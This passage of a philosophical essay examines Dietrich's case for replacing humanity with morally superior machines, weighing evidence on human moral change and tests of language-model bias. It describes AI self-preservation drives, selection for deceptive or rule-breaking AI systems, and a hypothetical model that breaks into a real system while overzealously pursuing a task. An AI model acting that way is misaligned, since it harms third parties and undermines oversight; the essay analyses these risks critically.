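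Two newer reviews differ on how much contact between groups achieves on average. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, included only experiments whose designers had announced their main measures in advance, which kept them from choosing the most favourable ones later. Across 41 such experiments, with 39,623 participants, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. That is like raising the share of people who behave well from 50 to 54 percent. As in Iraq, contact changed how people treated those they had met more than how they treated the rest of the group. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, reviewed 61 experiments with in-person contact and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.15 for those registered in advance. He found that contact also improved behaviour and attitudes towards the whole group.

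The lower figures are more believable. They are disappointing, but they are weak evidence of a limit on how much behaviour can change, because the median programme in Lowe's review gave people one hour of contact, and half of the programmes introduced them to only one member of the other group.

The trials on family violence lasted longer. In 1978 David Olds and colleagues began enrolling 400 women in and around Elmira, New York, who were pregnant with their first child. Most were poor, unmarried or teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive regular visits from a nurse during pregnancy and until the child was two. *Long-term Effects of Home Visitation on Maternal Life Course and Child Abuse and Neglect* (1997) gives the results after 15 years. Visited mothers averaged 0.29 verified reports of abuse or neglect, 46 percent fewer than the average of 0.54 in the comparison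 group.

The Elmira visits did less good in homes with a lot of domestic violence, which are the homes most like Dietrich's example of the violent stepfather. And when Michael Robling and colleagues tested a version of the programme on 1,645 young mothers in England, they found no clear reduction in maltreatment. But the English comparison group also had midwives and health visitors, so the trial mostly compared one kind of help with another. Its result therefore doesn't show that English families were already near the ceiling.

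One of the better trials on sexual violence by men took place in Rwanda. Kate Doyle and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,199 couples who were expecting a baby or had young children either to a discussion programme called Bandebereho or to a comparison group. The men met in small groups for up to 15 sessions to talk about fatherhood, shared decisions and violence, and their partners joined about half the sessions. Nearly two years after the trial began, the odds that a woman in the programme reported sexual violence by her partner in the past year were about a third of those in the comparison group. After six years they were still about half. The women knew whether they had taken part, which may have influenced their answers, and the programme did not address rape by strangers. Even so, a few months of discussion seem to have prevented a good deal of rape within marriage, without the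 draconian measures that Dietrich thought teaching might require.

### Violence over the long run

Trials run for years at most, so they can't show where improvement stops. Records of killing go back much further. In *The Phylogenetic Roots of Human Lethal Violence* (2016), José María Gómez and colleagues tried to estimate how violent humans would be if ancestry alone determined it. They collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of each species' deaths caused by its own members. Related species tend to have similar shares, so the team could predict the human share from our position in the mammal family tree. They predicted 2 percent of all deaths, compared with about 0.3 percent for the ancestor of all mammals.

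This supports Dietrich's claim that evolution has something to do with murder. Gómez and colleagues then compared the predicted inherited rate, 2 percent of deaths, with data from about 600 human populations. The rate in small prehistoric societies was close to 2 percent. It was well above that in many Iron Age and medieval populations, and it is below that in modern ones. In western Europe today, roughly one person in 100,000 dies by homicide each year and about 1,000 in 100,000 die of any cause, so homicide accounts for about 0.1 percent of deaths, a twentieth of the inherited rate.

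The 2 percent estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the animal figures combine infanticide, cannibalism and fights between adults, which probably have different causes. Close relatives can also differ greatly. Chimpanzees kill one another far more often than bonobos do, and humans are equally related to both. The human figures are also disputed. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), put violent deaths in prehistoric societies at about 15 percent, and Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's list favoured sites with unusually many violent deaths. But on either figure, people with much the same evolved psychology have killed one another at very different rates.

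Europe has the best long-term record of homicide. Manuel Eisner, in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), combined court and coroners' records from several countries. Homicide rates were commonly between 20 and 50 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages and had fallen to around 1 by the middle of the twentieth century. The decline came early in England and the Low Countries and much later in Italy.

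Medieval homicide estimates are uncertain, mainly because historians often have to guess a town's population, but only an enormous error could account for a twentyfold decline. Better medicine explains some of the recent fall, since victims now survive wounds that would once have killed them, but English rates were already below 2 per 100,000 around 1800, when surgeons could do little for a stab wound. Peter Frost and Henry Harpending (2015) proposed that the change was partly genetic, because courts executed so many violent men before they could have more children. Nobody has shown this, and genes can't explain faster swings, such as those in the American homicide rate, which doubled between 1960 and 1980 and had more than halved by 2014.

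War is the strongest reason for doubt. Homicide statistics leave out the tens of millions of people who died in Europe's two world wars, after most of the decline in homicide had taken place. Pinker argues that war has become less deadly too. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) reply that a few very large wars account for most war deaths, so several quiet decades are too few to establish a trend. They are probably right about the statistics, so the European record shows that societies can make everyday killing rare, but not that they have removed the risk of major wars.

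If there is a limit to moral improvement, homicide rates should stop falling at some level above zero. Western European rates have flattened at around 1 per 100,000, but Japan's is roughly a quarter of that, so 1 per 100,000 is not the lowest rate humans can reach. Any rate that approaches zero must also flatten eventually, whether or not evolution is involved. People in these countries almost certainly still have the capacity for murder, but very few now act on it.

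### Better conditions or better biology

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a theory of why behaviour can change so much. They argue that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response, which develops where people face the dangers that strangers posed to early humans: violence, infectious disease and competition for scarce resources. In their view, people who are safe, healthy and reasonably well off can extend moral concern to outsiders with less risk, and institutions can spread this practice. They use this theory to argue against "evoconservatives", their name for people who think that evolved tribalism sets narrow limits on how far moral concern can reach.

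They point to the abolition of slavery and to laws against cruelty to animals. Animals cannot return a favour or form an alliance, so a morality that evolved purely for cooperation within the group should not have extended to them. The theory also predicts that progress can reverse. A politician who persuades people that foreigners carry disease or crime may bring back the hostile response even if the threat is imaginary.

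The main reply is that the evidence for this conditional response is thin. Much of it compares countries, and those with more infectious disease also tend to be poorer and worse governed, so it is difficult to tell which condition matters. Mousa's footballers fit the theory only in part. They had good reason to feel threatened, yet they became friendlier to the Muslims they played with, while remaining wary of strangers. And if tolerance needs lasting safety and prosperity, a critic can argue, as Dietrich probably would, that the next famine or war will end it. This makes moral progress fragile, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on it, and people can work to protect the safety and prosperity it depends on.

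Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu agree with much more of Dietrich's diagnosis. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools. People care mostly about those close to them and about the near future, and a thousand deaths don't move them a thousand times as much as one. These limits did less damage when nobody could harm more than a few others at once. Now a small group might kill millions with a biological weapon, and billions of people together are changing the climate. Persson and Savulescu think moral education helps but works too slowly, so they want research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

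John Harris replied that such treatment could take away the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little value. This is not very convincing as a general objection, since a kind upbringing also makes cruelty less likely and nobody thinks it destroys freedom. The practical objections are stronger. Oxytocin, a hormone that Persson and Savulescu discuss as a possible means, made Dutch volunteers favour their own group in experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011), and other researchers have since failed to repeat many of the early findings about it. The people who most need a moral drug are the least likely to volunteer for one. Compelling them would bring back the draconian measures, and the people who set the dose would be morally defective too.

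Dietrich doesn't discuss biomedical enhancement in either the 2007 or the 2011 text. He considers only education and social change as alternatives to replacing humanity. The omission is strange because his own plan comes close to enhancement. In 2007 he expects science to discover the algorithms that govern the human mind, after which engineers could "remove at least some of the parts responsible for behaving abominably" from the machine version. Anyone who understood the mind that well would also have a much better chance of treating people, even though editing a program is surely easier than editing a brain. Dietrich gives no reason why humanity should choose extinction before trying such treatment.

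## Could machines do better? Philosophical objections and tests of AI systems

Even if people cannot become much better morally, replacing them with machines would help only if the machines were better. Dietrich proposed one design in 2007 and another in 2011, and the two have different weaknesses.

### Installing a moral theory

In 2007 Dietrich wanted to program the machines with "our best moral theories", by which he meant theories whose rules hold everywhere and protect everyone alike, such as the rule that people should not normally hurt others. Machines that followed these theories would not discriminate by race, religion or tribe. He also wanted engineers to leave out some of the mental algorithms behind bad behaviour. He rated the prospects "modestly high".

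It is hard to say which theories are best, though. Dietrich thinks some questions will still puzzle the machines, including whether morality depends on the results of an act or on the act itself. His engineers would have to choose a theory before that question was settled. Their choice could determine whether a machine kills one innocent person to save five, as a theory based only on results might require, or lets the five die because it never kills the innocent.

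Installing a principle also doesn't determine how a machine will interpret it. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that strict definitions make a machine behave mechanically in cases where people would make exceptions, while freedom to interpret lets it find loopholes. In his example of a loophole, from the film *I, Robot*, a computer ordered to keep humans from harm decides to enslave them for their own protection. Arvan also examines GenEth, a program for analysing ethical dilemmas, which agreed with five ethicists 88 percent of the time on 24 test questions. He objects that even 99 percent agreement would be unacceptable if the remaining one percent included something monstrous. This objection seems right, and it applies to any test that only counts agreements.

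The plan to cut out the bad parts of the mind assumes that they are separate from the good parts. If Daly and Wilson are right, abuse by stepparents comes from lacking the love that parents feel for their own children. An engineer who removed every preference for one's own kin would remove that love too. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* raises a related problem for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many mental shortcuts work well in most circumstances, so anyone who wants to remove a model's biases must first decide which shortcuts to keep.

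### Adding sympathy

By 2011 Dietrich thought the key ingredient was sympathy. He wrote that intelligence alone would not supply it, because there are plenty of intelligent evil people. But he thought sympathy would be easier to build than it sounds. He argued that humans are conscious machines made of meat, so a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious too. He wrote that "consciousness is got for free", and he would expect it even in a robot cockroach.

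The human example shows that an intelligent machine can be conscious, but not that every intelligent machine must be. Dietrich admits that "we are clueless" about what produces consciousness. If he is right, it may depend on some feature of living brains that an intelligent computer would lack. The inference from intelligence to consciousness is safer for a machine that closely copies the organisation of a human brain. David Chalmers, whose book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) Dietrich cites, argues that such a copy would be conscious whatever its material. But a close copy would also have our evolved preferences. Engineers could leave out parts of the human mind, but the more they omit, the less reason they have to think that the machine is conscious.

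Dietrich then claims that the Copernican turn, the recognition that others matter as oneself does, "of itself gives rise to ongoing sympathy". But earlier in the chapter he says that sympathy is part of the turn and that intellect alone cannot complete it. A machine would therefore need sympathy before it could make the turn that is supposed to produce it. Children may escape this circle because evolution gave them some fellow feeling to start with. A machine without that inheritance would need engineers to supply the initial concern. Dietrich just writes "Voila" at this point and doesn't explain how they would do it.

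Dietrich thinks that once the machines had sympathy, extending it to everyone would be trivial. In his view, they would instantly do what humans haven't managed in 200,000 years, and would know slavery was wrong as soon as they considered it. This would make sense if slow reasoning were the main obstacle to moral progress, but in his account others matter because they are like oneself. A machine that never ate, aged or feared death might reasonably wonder how much it had in common with humans, as humans wonder about insects, and thinking faster wouldn't ensure that it found them similar enough to matter.

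Finally, Dietrich infers from the machines' moral superiority that "they wouldn't kill us". But by his own account, being morally superior to humans is a low bar. He says the machines would not be perfect angels, and in 2007 he expected some of them to be bad. More awkwardly for his argument, a machine that shared his view of humans as asteroids and valued all species equally would have a moral reason to get rid of us. Only a firm rule against killing would restrain it, and whether it had one would depend on the moral question he leaves open.

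### Who decides what counts as better?

Dietrich's engineers would have the same moral limits as everyone else, yet they would have to recognise a morality better than their own and build it. He could reply that people can know what is right and still fail to do it. A lazy person can describe a hard-working one, and Dietrich does say that some humans can see how to extend morality. This reply is fair where the builders and the machine agree about what is right and the machine is simply better at doing it, but it works less well where they disagree. Programmers can build a chess program that beats them because everyone agrees on who has won. If slave owners had built a moral machine and it had demanded abolition, many of them would have thought it was faulty and tried to fix it.

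Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) raise a similar worry in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, which quotes Dietrich's 2001 article. They question the case for machines that make moral judgements and act on them without a human deciding each case. They argue that calling such machines better than people assumes that there are moral truths and that people can know them. If a machine discovered moral truths that everyone else had missed, people would have to take its superiority on faith.

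Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer this objection with the example of a self-driving car that must either swerve into a tree, killing its passenger, or continue and kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, but the car might have time to weigh the moral considerations. They think this would be an improvement even if there were no objective moral truths. But it would be an improvement only if the car weighed the considerations sensibly, so some standard is still necessary. Dietrich's central examples don't need a controversial standard, because almost every moral theory counts a world with less rape and child abuse as better, other things being equal. The objection is a more serious problem for his hope of installing a complete moral theory.

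Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that an unemotional machine could judge well, because emotion may be a necessary part of moral judgement. Formosa and Ryan reply that emotions may be essential to good decisions in humans but not in general. They add that engineers can program a functional equivalent of guilt, which affects a machine's choices without the machine feeling anything. This dispute bears more on Dietrich's 2007 design than on his 2011 one, which already includes felt sympathy. In the later design, Dietrich agrees with his critics that morality needs emotion, and his problem is how to build it.

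The last objection is that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan accept the danger but call it "morally perverse" to refuse better decision-makers so that humans can go on making worse choices. People could keep practising in their relationships, in deciding how to live, and even in video games. Dietrich could reply that his plan would eventually leave no humans to lose the skill. But until then humans would need good moral judgement, especially to decide whether the machines deserved to replace them.

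Formosa and Ryan only partly support Dietrich. They mostly set conscious machines aside and defend using machines for particular jobs, such as driving or sorting patients by urgency. A car that makes better emergency decisions than its owner would be welcome, but it would be far less than a successor to humanity.

### Is it enough to lack an evolutionary past?

Dietrich expects machines to be morally better than us mainly because they would have no evolutionary past like ours. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, relies on a similar idea, although his argument for replacing humanity is about giving future beings better lives. He assumes it will be "comparatively easy" to avoid giving artificial minds our cruelty, aggression and arbitrary biases, arguing briefly that these are vices of our species and not of every possible intelligent being.

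Machines probably need not have the moral defects that evolution gave humans, but leaving those defects out may not be easy, and the result may not be good. Dietrich says that evolution made people moral as well as immoral, so a machine without an evolutionary past would lack both inheritances. It could also acquire dangerous tendencies without evolving. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it to reach the goal.

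Machines might also acquire an evolutionary history. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), points out that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, some way for traits to carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since developers try many versions, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever does well. Competing companies and armies would tend to adopt the systems that gave them an advantage, including some that deceived people or broke rules when that was useful. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they promote their own spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

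One reply is that humans do the selecting. People bred dogs to be friendly, and customers would presumably avoid a treacherous AI. But customers notice harm to themselves sooner than harm to strangers, and a government that feared losing a war might accept considerable risk. Hendrycks thinks careful design and cooperation between developers could counteract the pressure toward selfishness, so he doesn't consider selfish machines inevitable. His argument is still a particular problem for Dietrich, because if humans were gone, the machines would go on making new versions of themselves with no breeder to correct them.

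Arvan thinks a machine that learned morality by observing people would reproduce their failures, and might magnify them because of its greater abilities. He cites a Microsoft chatbot that learned to produce racist and genocidal remarks in less than 24 hours. Like Dietrich, though, he thinks machines could do better than people. He proposes giving them the ability and motive to imagine possible pasts and futures from different people's perspectives, which he believes is how humans work out what moral rules require.

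### What tests of AI systems have found

Dietrich imagined engineers who understood the human mind and programmed a version of it without the moral defects. Developers instead train today's language models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust them with further training, often based on people's ratings of their answers. The models have no human genes, but they learn a great deal from what humans wrote. Their faults therefore can't refute Dietrich's claim about machines designed from scratch, but they are better evidence about Shiller's assumption that human vices are easy to leave out.

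Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models for in-group bias. They had each model write 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and a separate program rated each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Sentences that people had written on the web were rated in the same way.

| Source of the sentences | Odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, compared with "They are" | Odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, compared with "We are" |
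|---|---|---|
| People writing on the web | 68% higher | 70% higher |
| 56 models that could complete the bare phrase | 93% higher | 115% higher |
| Three older model families | 86% higher | 83% higher |
| The same families after training on partisan tweets | 361% higher | 550% higher |

For example, if 30 percent of a typical model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 45 percent of its "We are" sentences would be. Most of the 56 models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average on each bias. Models with extra training to follow instructions or suit users' preferences generally showed less bias. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found that in Chinese, too, instruction training often reduced the gap in positive and negative tone, but a gap in toxic language was more persistent.

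A model's completions of "We are" don't necessarily show loyalty to a group, because the model may only be continuing the sentence as people usually do. So the experiment is better evidence about what models learn from text than about how they would treat anyone. When Hu and colleagues removed the positive "We are" and negative "They are" sentences from the partisan tweets before training, their small model ended up about as biased as before, or less. This result favours Dietrich, because parents can't control a child's upbringing that precisely.

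Moral dilemmas come closer to the choices that Dietrich cares about. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several leading models of the time and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of others, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people. This is encouraging, although a model can easily give altruistic answers because it has no money or time to lose.

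In other dilemmas the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. A second experiment, with 490 participants, replicated this result and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice even though the action was the same. For example, a model might advise against both reporting a colleague and keeping quiet about him. People did not show this tendency. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that developers had probably introduced both biases through this training, which was meant to make the models more useful.

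The wording of a test can also affect its results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Results from a single phrasing, favorable or not, therefore deserve little trust.

Dietrich's plan would suffer especially if machines favoured one another over humans. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between items such as consumer products and scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description. Human judges sometimes leaned the same way, but less strongly. This bias could disadvantage people who write their own job applications, for example, but it needn't involve loyalty to machines. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written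 Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing over that of other models, which suggests that models share a taste in style. Models can also pick up human prejudice against machines. In *Road Rage Against the Machine* (2026), Chu, Liu and colleagues report that language models share people's tendency to blame driverless cars too readily.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. But these ratings measure how good the advice seems. Someone who reads one persuasive answer can't tell whether the model would have given the opposite answer if the question had been worded differently.

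Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests focused mainly on whether models matched human judgements in carefully chosen scenarios. Such tests can reveal that a model is worse than people, but they can't show that it is better, because a model would lose marks for rejecting a prejudice that most of its judges shared.

A machine's conduct matters more than its advice, and it could do harm without any of the motives that worry Dietrich. Suppose a company tests how well a model can break into computers. It tells the model that the targets are simulated but mistakenly leaves it connected to the internet. In trying to finish the task, the model might ignore signs that the targets were real and break into a stranger's system. The false briefing would be a partial excuse, and a human tester might make the same mistake. But the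 harm would come from pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly, which a machine could do without an evolutionary past or any concern for kin, tribe or mates.
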